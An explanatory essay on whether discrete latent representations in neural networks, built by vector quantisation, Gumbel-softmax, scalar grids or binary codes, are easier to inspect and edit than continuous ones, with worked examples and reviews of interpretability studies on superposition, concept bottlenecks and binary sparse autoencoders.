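# Inspecting and editing discrete versus continuous latent representations

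## How networks store information in discrete and in continuous form

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are its activations, and the whole list is a vector. This vector contains the information about the input that later layers use to compute the output. Researchers call it a latent representation, or a latent for short. In most networks each entry can be any real number, which makes the latent continuous. A discrete latent has entries from a finite set, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 512, or 0 and 1.

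Continuous latents are hard for people to read and to change in a targeted way. Some researchers argue that discrete latents are easier to inspect, edit and reason over, because a person can list every value they can take. That argument relies on several premises about how making latents discrete affects a network, and some of these could be true even if others are false.

An autoencoder is a simple example of a network with a latent. Its encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image. The network is trained to make the output match the input. If the latent can hold less information than the input, it forms a bottleneck, and the encoder has to leave something out. Sander Dieleman's essay *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that the word "latent" has drifted from its meaning in statistics. In the newer sense, a latent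 is often just a fixed function of the input. It doesn't represent a known physical quantity, so an entry of 0.8 has no unit or label.

### Why continuous activations are hard to read

The usual explanation starts from distributed representation, in which a network spreads each concept over many entries and uses each entry for many concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Smolensky (1986) with the point that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons.

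Sometimes there is no reason for a network's features to line up with the individual entries of its vectors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, changes every entry but leaves what the model computes unchanged, so inspecting a single entry is pointless. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which gives the individual entries, called neurons, a special status. Many of these neurons still respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic.

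Elhage and colleagues proposed that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

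A case from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, is small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 1 or 0, share a single number:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 that only the second is. Zero usually means that neither is present, but it also occurs when both are. If each feature appears independently with probability $p$, both appear together with probability $p^2$, or in one input in 10,000 when $p = 0.01$. At that rate, a decoder that zeroes out negative values recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the features are. Someone who probes the network with a linear readout could therefore conclude that a feature is barely present when the network has stored it almost perfectly.

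Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features each align with their own neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues doubted how far their toy-model results carried over to real networks.

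In 2026 several groups went further and questioned whether neurons are that hard to read. Arora and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described with about as few active neurons as active features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features. In October Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

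Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons. Facts can apparently be readable even when they are spread across many neurons, so they may be easier to inspect than to edit.

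According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. Even if every neuron has a clean meaning, there are many continuous strengths to read for each token (a word or piece of a word). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its loss (the measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then held the loss to the same 2.9% rise across 23 open models. Within each of the four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a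 larger number. The biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

### Four ways to make a latent discrete

**Vector quantisation** replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. The list is the codebook, and each entry $e_j$ is a code. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built the method into an autoencoder, the VQ-VAE. For an encoder output $z$ and a codebook of $K$ entries, the decoder receives

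$$z_q = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose the codebook holds three codes, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are:

- to code 1: 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73
- to code 2: 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13
- to code 3: 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13

Code 2 is the closest, so the decoder receives (1, 0). Nothing later in the network can recover the remainder, (0.8, 0.3) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.3), from the code. An activation of (0.9, −0.1) would have produced the same output. Two numbers between −1 and 1, each given to two decimal places, can form 201² = 40,401 different pairs, which the codebook reduces to three.

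**One-hot variables** take exactly one of $K$ values, written as a vector with a single 1. Here the network computes a probability $\pi_i$ for each value and draws one at random. A convenient way to draw is to add random noise $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log-probability and take the largest:

$$z = \text{one-hot}\left(\arg\max_i\,[g_i + \log \pi_i]\right)$$

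Picking the largest is an all-or-nothing step, and that blocks training. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced it with a smooth approximation:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the choice is. If the three noisy scores are 1, 2 and 0.5, then $\tau = 1$ gives roughly (0.23, 0.63, 0.14), a blend of all three values. At $\tau = 0.1$ the middle entry is above 0.9999, so the vector is effectively one-hot. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Although the variable is called discrete, it stays continuous until the temperature has been lowered or someone forces it to take a single value.

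**Finite scalar quantisation** does away with the learned codebook. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, shrink the latent to a few dimensions, usually fewer than ten, squash each one into a fixed range and round it to a whole number:

$$\hat z_i = \text{round}\left(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\right)$$

With an odd number of levels $L$, each dimension takes one of $L$ values. An even $L$ requires a slightly asymmetric squashing function. Three dimensions with three levels each give 3³ = 27 codes, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1). For $L = 3$, squashing the activation (0.8, 0.3) gives about (0.66, 0.29), which rounds to (1, 0).

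**Binary codes** keep one bit per dimension:

$$b_i = 1 \text{ if } z_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The same activation becomes (1, 1), as does any other pair of positive numbers. The video tokenizer in *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) uses this kind of scheme, called lookup-free quantisation because there is no codebook to search. A variant, binary spherical quantisation, first rescales the vector to length 1. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes lookup-free codes as cutting space into boxes and spherical codes as sitting evenly spaced on a sphere.

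All of these can be compared by their number of bits. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a latent made of $T$ codes, each with $K$ possible values, as $T \log_2 K$ bits, and measures the loss by the average squared remainder (0.13 in the worked example). Two latents with the same number of bits can look very different when inspected. Eighteen bits could be one choice from a list of 262,144 codes or eighteen separate yes-or-no values. In the second case, a network can spread a concept over several bits and use each bit for several concepts, so a discrete representation can be distributed too.

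### Training through a step without a slope

Networks learn by gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each number would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Quantisation blocks this process because a small change in its input can leave the output the same. In the example, changing 0.8 to 0.81 still gives code 2, so the slope is zero and the encoder gets no signal for adjusting its weights.

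The standard fix is to pretend that the step isn't there. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this the straight-through estimator and credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. In code it is one line:

$$z_q = z + \text{sg}(e_k - z)$$

The term sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. In the forward pass, the two $z$ terms cancel and the decoder receives $e_k$. In the backward pass, the bracket contributes nothing and the gradient passes to $z$ unchanged. In the example, training computes a correction at (1, 0) but applies it at (0.8, 0.3), which is strictly speaking wrong. The 2013 paper already described the estimator as biased, with the right sign guaranteed only for a single layer. Fang and colleagues show that, for a smooth decoder, the squared error in the gradient shrinks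 along with the squared remainder, so the trick works best when quantisation discards little.

It also leaves the codebook with no gradient of its own. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore train with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lVert \text{sg}(z) - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \text{sg}(e_k) \rVert^2$$

The middle term is the codebook loss, which pulls the chosen code towards the encoder's output. Moving code 2 a tenth of the way would take it from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.03). The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the code, because otherwise the outputs could keep growing while the codes lagged behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.25 and saw no real difference in results for values between 0.1 and 2.0. Finite scalar quantisation needs neither term because its grid is fixed.

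### Codebook collapse

Only the chosen code gets an update, and this causes the best-known failure of vector quantisation, codebook collapse, in which a large part of the codebook falls out of use. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, attribute this to changes in the encoder during training. Each training step shifts the encoder's outputs a little, while a code that wasn't chosen stays where it was. Outputs that used to land near that code may drift closer to another, and it may never be chosen again. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) puts more weight on the codes' starting positions. If the initial codes don't resemble the spread of the encoder's outputs, some have no outputs near them to begin with. The two accounts are compatible, since a code can start far from the encoder's outputs or end up far from them during training.

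Researchers often measure collapse by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of code use, which gives the effective number of codes in use. A network that uses only four of its 1,024 codes, equally often, has a perplexity of 4. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that moving idle codes to where recent encoder outputs lie improves reconstruction. Fixed grids mostly avoid collapse. In an image generator with about a thousand codes, Mentzer and colleagues found 81% of codes in use with vector quantisation and 100% with finite scalar quantisation, though image quality was almost identical. *Open-MAGVIT2* (2024) reports full use of 2¹⁸ codes with lookup-free quantisation.

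Fang and colleagues prove that a codebook can use every code and still fit badly, although under mild conditions a codebook with the smallest possible remainder uses every code. They also find that modern vector quantisation loses less than scalar grids do when both are compared on the same latents at equal budgets. Mentzer and colleagues had found vector quantisation worse than scalar grids for large codebooks, but codebook collapse probably explains much of that result.

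### Compression first, legibility later

Engineers mostly adopted discrete latents to compress data and to generate new samples. Finite scalar quantisation comes from neural image compression. The VQ-VAE turned a 128 × 128 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a list of 512, which reduces 393,216 bits to 9,216, a factor of about 42.6. A second network then learned to produce such grids one code at a time. Dieleman's essay describes discretisation as critical to this approach, because models that generate step by step worked much better on discrete inputs at the time. According to the essay, most image, sound and video generators have since moved to diffusion, which builds an output by gradually removing noise, and have replaced the quantisation bottleneck. The VQ-VAE also did worse than a continuous counterpart on small images, needing 4.67 bits per dimension rather than 4.51 (lower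 is better).

Early papers on discrete representations gave some attention to whether people could interpret them. Jang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that discrete representations are "often more interpretable", citing earlier work, but their own experiments compared gradient estimators on prediction, image modelling and classification. Van den Oord and colleagues called discrete codes a natural fit for reasoning and planning in one sentence of their introduction, and reported that codes learned from speech tracked phonemes. However, none of the three terms in their VQ-VAE's loss depends on whether a code means anything to a person. In 2021, *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* stated that a categorical bottleneck allows each code to stand for a particular feature of the input, independently of the others. The stronger claim, that people can read such codes and steer a network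 by swapping them, comes mainly from later work, including work that puts codebooks inside language models.

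## What it means for a representation to be easy to inspect or easy to edit

*Depthwise Discrete Representation Learning* (Fostiropoulos, 2020) makes the common argument that discrete representations should be easier for people to interpret because people already treat language and symbols as discrete. The paper's experiments don't test this argument, since they measure how well discrete codes reconstruct data. Testing it requires a definition of "easy to interpret", and a small example can show how several possible definitions differ.

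### One object stored in three ways

Suppose a network stores objects that come in four colours (red, green, blue and yellow, numbered 0 to 3) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star, also 0 to 3). A blue square has colour $c = 2$ and shape $s = 1$. The network could give each of the 16 objects its own code, in whatever order training happens to produce. It could use two codes with four values each, one for colour and one for shape. Or it could store two continuous numbers, rotated by 45 degrees so that each one mixes colour and shape:

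$$h_1 = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt 2}$$

| Storage | Blue square | How to read the colour | How to make it red and keep the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-way code | 11 | Look up 11 in a table of 16 objects | Find the red square in the table, say code 6 |
| Two 4-way codes | (2, 1) | Look up 2 in a table of four colours | Replace 2 with 0, giving (0, 1) |
| Two rotated numbers | (0.71, 2.12) | Add the numbers and divide by √2 | Subtract 1.41 from both, giving (−0.71, 0.71) |

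A person can't tell from the numbers 11 and 6 that the two objects share a shape. Even with the table, turning objects red takes a different replacement code for each shape, because code 6 won't turn a blue star into a red star. With separate codes for colour and shape, the same swap turns any object red. A single code's table also grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with four values each would need 1,048,576 entries for a single code, but only 40 for ten separate codes.

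The rotated numbers look the hardest to inspect and edit, but the difficulty comes from the rotation, and anyone who knows the angle can undo it and make the edit exactly. An $h_2$ of 2.12 fits a red star, a green triangle, a blue square and a yellow circle, so the colour can't be read from that number alone. Editing one rotated number alone also fails. Copying $h_1$ from a red square into the blue square gives (−0.71, 2.12), which is a green triangle. Copying it from a red circle gives (0, 2.12), which corresponds to colour 1.5 and shape 1.5 and matches no object.

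Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) work through a similar case in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Their tiny network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two results and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true. The input (0, 1) gives hidden numbers of −0.34 and 0.94 and a total of −1.2. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60, its value for the input (1, 1), should turn "false and true" into "true and true". But the total rises only to −0.26, so the answer stays false. Once the rotation is undone, every such swap gives the right answer. When the rotation is unknown, their method searches for it by gradient descent. In a network trained to compare two pairs of items, the method found a rotation under which every swap had the predicted effect.

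Training can scramble discrete codes too. Suppose the network keeps the colour code $c$ but replaces the shape code $s$ with the remainder when $c + s$ is divided by 4. The blue square becomes (2, 3). The pair still identifies the object, and the colour is as easy to read as before. But the colour is now hard to edit, because changing the 2 to a 0 gives (0, 3), which is a red star instead of a red square.

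### What inspection requires

"Easy to inspect" covers four properties: a person can list the representation's values, each value has one meaning, that meaning stays the same across inputs, and the description includes everything the network uses.

A discrete representation directly provides only a list of symbols. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) makes a good case that this list is useful, because giving two video clips the same symbol implies that they are alike in some way, which can be tested statistically. Liu attached a quantiser with eight codes to a frozen video model, V-JEPA 2, and compared contrasting kinds of action. The codes' frequencies differed reliably between the kinds of action, but a code carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which kind a clip showed, whereas one bit would be enough to distinguish between two kinds. Liu accepts that a symbol has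 no intrinsic meaning and that someone has to establish its meaning by checking which conditions it occurs with.

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues count consistency and uniqueness among the traits a code needs to be interpretable. A code can lack a stable meaning even when there are enough codes for every value. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) describes two agents that had to communicate about objects with four shapes, four colours and four styles. The answering agent had 12 symbols, enough for one per value, but the agents developed a code in which the second symbol of an exchange had no meaning without the first. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), an intuitive code appeared only when the researchers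 greatly limited the symbols and removed one agent's memory.

Completeness is harder to check, because a label can be correct and still leave out information the network uses. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to output two probabilities for a handwritten digit: that it was a 4 and that it was a 5. The data contained no 4s or 5s, and half the digits were odd. A second network, given only these two probabilities, classified the digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reading the outputs as "not a 4, not a 5" would be correct for every image but would leave out the information the second network used.

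*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, splits this requirement further. Its "coverage" condition concerns the share of a prediction that comes from the labelled variables, with the remainder reported openly. Its "interpretation" condition concerns whether each label accurately describes its variable. A variable labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender can meet the first condition but fail the second. A third condition, "nativeness", requires the variables to be part of the computation that produces the output. Liu's codes don't meet it because V-JEPA 2 never uses them.

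Researchers disagree about how strictly to limit leakage, meaning information a model carries beyond its labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that lists of human concepts are usually incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles from a list that omits scales, so some unlabelled information may be necessary for accuracy. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment and might encode evidence of metastasis in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga's position is reasonable if the aim is accurate answers that improve when people correct the concepts, but it doesn't justify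 the claim that a person can see everything the model relies on.

### What editing requires

An edit should have the intended effect, leave everything else alone and produce a state that the network can handle. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned the first two requirements into scores. They run a language model on a sentence about Paris and replace one feature with the value it takes for Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia. It should still say that people in Paris speak French. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes as it should, and the Isolation score is the share in which other attributes stay put. Huang and colleagues combine them:

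$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}\right)$$

The Cause and Isolation scores should also be reported separately, because very different edits can have the same average. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and one that replaces the whole representation of Paris with Tokyo's gets roughly the reverse, so both average about 0.5. Perfect scores on both may be impossible for some attributes, since a city's country determines its continent.

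Huang and colleagues take replacement values from real runs because most conceivable edits would set a feature to a value that no input produces. Even so, values from different runs can combine into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the circle's rightmost point and the vertical one from its top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the set of natural states unless that set is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The edit above that took $h_1$ from a red circle also produced a state outside the natural set. The two 4-way codes avoid this problem because every combination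 of colour and shape exists.

An edit can move a representation outside the states that ordinary inputs produce. This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, but it is a problem if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs don't use, because the output may then look right for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common editing methods, though they stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods' results. Madsen and colleagues also require that a person be able to predict the size of the change in the output, within a set tolerance, before running the edited network.

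### Discrete, sparse, disentangled and grounded

A representation can be discrete, sparse, disentangled or grounded without having the other three properties. People who argue for discrete codes often expect all four together. Eaton and colleagues complain that earlier work assumed a link between disentanglement and human meaning without demonstrating it.

- **Discrete only.** Number the 16 coloured shapes in random order and write each number as four bits. Each bit is on for half of the objects, and those eight objects needn't have anything in common.
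- **Sparse only.** Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, one type of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. Its few active entries had continuous strengths and mostly corresponded to no true feature. Another type recovered 99.9% of the features, so sparse codes can match real features, but being sparse doesn't guarantee it.
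- **Disentangled only.** *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) imagines a variable for predicting share prices that blends public opinion, consumer confidence and the likely course of interest rates. It could be the most independent factor in the data and still be hard for a person to name. It would also be continuous and active all the time.
- **Grounded only.** Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network with three continuous entries, each giving the probability that a particular hidden quantity was positive. Each entry predicted its own quantity best, so its label fitted. It also predicted the other two better than chance, although all three quantities were independent in the data.

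*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) separates two properties within disentanglement. A code is "modular" if each entry carries information about at most one factor, and "explicit" if a simple calculation recovers the factor. The rotated numbers are not modular, but they are fairly explicit, since one addition recovers the colour. A representation can also be modular without being compact. Storing an angle as its sine and cosine takes two entries instead of one, but it keeps 359 degrees close to 1 degree, which a single number wouldn't.

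### The argument in four premises

The case for discrete latents depends on these premises:

1. A latent with finitely many values leaves nothing hidden, because a person can list everything it could pass on.
2. Its discrete axes match real factors of the data, such as colour and shape.
3. Each code has one meaning, which stays the same across inputs.
4. Swapping a code changes only what the person meant to change.

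The conclusion is that discrete latents are easier to inspect and edit than continuous ones.

Only premise 1 is about finiteness. The others are about what training produces, and they can fail separately. The single 16-way code satisfies premises 1 and 3, since each code stands for exactly one object, but it has no separate axis for colour. The scrambled pair has an equally short list of values, but a 3 in its second position means a square if the object is blue and a star if it is red. Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. If the training data contained no yellow stars, the colour and shape codes could still be clear, but turning a blue star yellow would give the decoder a pair of codes it never received during training.

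Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, which compares discrete and continuous latents. A continuous latent whose directions are known can pass the same tests, as the rotated numbers do once someone has undone the rotation. The comparison also depends on how often discrete training produces clean codes and how hard it is to find equally clean directions in a continuous network.

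### What a fair comparison needs

If researchers label a discrete model's codes by hand or train them with supervision, they should also use the same labels to search the continuous baseline's latent space for meaningful directions. Ridgeway and Mozer concede that comparing their weakly supervised method with an unsupervised one was "not exactly fair". A random control is also useful. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of sparse autoencoders at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test and 0.73 on editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A high score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

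The models also need to perform the task equally well. A network that stored only colour would be very easy to read, but it would be useless for any task that depended on shape. Espinosa Zarlenga found that bird classifiers that limit unlabelled information lose more accuracy when the list of concepts is short. Madsen and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter interpretable model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times more compute. Because compute differs in that comparison, their scaling experiments are better evidence of how the concept layer affects performance. They compared architectures with and without the layer across a range of compute budgets and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale.

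Examples suggest what a code means, especially if they are sampled at random rather than picked for clarity, but researchers also need interventions to establish that the network uses the code that way. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested interventions on four language models by trying to steer their answers towards topics such as chess, coffee and snow. They separately measured whether the topic appeared and whether the text stayed coherent. The edits often damaged coherence and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. Edits to discrete codes inside a language model should also be compared with prompting.

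## Whether a limited set of values stops information from hiding

Suppose a researcher labels a feature in a language model "cooking", and the network stores the feature's strength in eight bits, so it can take 256 values. Someone who only checks whether the feature is on learns at most one bit, while later layers can use all eight. For example, a strength of 0.31 could mean cooking in a recipe, and 0.35 cooking in a lawsuit. If the feature can only be 0 or 1, later layers have no such differences to use. This is the most direct argument for premise 1, that a latent with finitely many values leaves nothing hidden.

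The way researchers label features gives the argument some support. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the usual procedure, in which a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and summarises what they share. Passages that activate the feature more weakly can be quite different. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, show a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M that activates strongly inside the documentation of Python code, but activates on a mixture of other text in the bottom three tenths of its range.

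Concept bottleneck models provide the best evidence that limiting the values helps. These networks first predict labelled concepts, such as "black wings", and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage by comparing a model's value for a concept, $\hat c_i$, with the true label $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

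Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the correct answer $y$. A positive score means the model's value reveals more about the answer than the true label does. Models with hard concepts (0 or 1) scored close to zero on every dataset. Models with soft concepts (probabilities) leaked, and accuracy alone didn't expose it. Two soft models trained on images of 3D shapes got every concept and answer right, but when Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

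The training method accounts for part of this advantage, because the hard models also learned their concepts separately from the task, so training did not reward them for adding information about it. But a test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also suggests that limiting concepts to discrete values helps keep out hidden information. With shuffled concept labels, a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. Hard models stayed at or near chance, while a model that used continuous concept activations remained almost as accurate as with the true labels.

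### Forcing language-model features to be on or off

Concept bottleneck models have labels that tell each concept what to represent. The features of a sparse autoencoder have none, so limiting their values might simply change what they represent. Quirke and colleagues tested this on sparse autoencoders and on transcoders, which have the same design but predict the output of a network component from its input. In both, an encoder gives every feature a score, a step called TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder adds up one vector per active feature, scaled by its strength. Quirke and colleagues inserted one more step:

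$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\left[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\right] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

If four features score 2.3, 0.4, −0.1 and 1.7 and $k = 2$, TopK leaves (2.3, 0, 0, 1.7) and binarising gives (1, 0, 0, 1). The decoder no longer receives any information about which of the two remaining features was stronger. The model was trained through the binarising step with a straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.

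They then scored 400 features from each trained model, 100 from each of four layers. For every feature, the language model Llama 3.1 read 40 passages in which it fires and wrote an explanation. Given that explanation, Llama judged 50 passages in which the feature fires and 50 random ones in which it doesn't. The detection score measures how well it could tell whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and the fuzzing score whether it fires on a highlighted token. Both are F1 scores:

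$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. With 40 correct detections, 10 false alarms and 10 misses, the score is 0.8. The passages came from the whole range of activation strengths, so a continuous feature scores lower if its weak activations occur on unrelated text.

On SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on fuzzing in every layer and for every $k$ tested, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately, and inserting them into the language model raised its loss more. The gain in interpretability disappeared, and often reversed, when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on over half of all tokens, and they could find no meaning in it. No continuous feature in that layer fired on more than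 10% of tokens.

Weighting features by how often they fire can change the average score a lot. In a made-up case, nine features score 0.9 and each fires on one token in 1,000, while a tenth scores 0.3 and fires on 500 in 1,000. The plain average is 0.84 and the weighted average is 0.31. The plain average is useful for somebody searching for a good feature on a particular topic. The weighted average is closer to what somebody needs to understand what the model does with a given sentence, because the tenth feature fires on half of all tokens.

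Frequent features can't be dismissed as unimportant, either. Quirke and colleagues grouped binary features by fuzzing score, with about the same number of firings in each group, and switched off one group at a time. Each group affected the model's loss by about the same amount, except for two with very high scores. Continuous sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of them in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

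The result for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B doesn't fit the negative conclusion. Binary transcoders stayed ahead there even after weighting:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This result comes from one training run, while the small-model results are averages of three, so it isn't strong evidence that binary features work better at scale. But it makes the reversal look less general than the paper's abstract suggests.

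Sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a known concept from a few features, also gave mixed results. Quirke and colleagues write that binary transcoders did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. But in their table, binary transcoders scored higher in three of the four layers and lower in the earliest layer, both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, binary transcoders led in those three layers by 1.7 to 6.6 points.

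A perfect score can overstate how well people understand a feature. One binary feature got perfect detection and fuzzing scores with an explanation about the verb "search", yet it failed to fire on several uses of the word. The scores didn't reflect these failures because the negative examples were random passages, few of which would have mentioned searching. A binary feature that is off therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

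### Where the ambiguity goes

Quirke and colleagues suspect that training pushed the information that weak activations used to carry into the high-frequency features. They conclude that it may be impossible to remove polysemanticity completely, though they say they can't prove this. They don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

Their explanation is plausible because frequent features can carry more information than rare ones. A yes-or-no feature that fires on one token in 1,000 carries about 0.011 bits per token, while one that fires on half of all tokens carries a full bit. If training can't use how strongly a feature fires, frequent features are an efficient way to recover the lost detail. Showing that the information once held in those strengths actually moved into frequent features would require tracing it in both models.

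Some frequent features may also represent things that are always relevant. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied continuous features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in the language model Gemma 2 2B. When they removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no frequent features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect. Some of the frequent features tracked a token's distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph, and one pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token. A token's position in a sentence can take many values, so representing it with on-or-off features requires more than one.

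*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a related mathematical account of continuous autoencoders. When a quantity varies constantly instead of being zero most of the time, the best autoencoder with non-negative features represents it with two features that point in opposite directions. The training data can therefore produce features that are often active, even without binarising.

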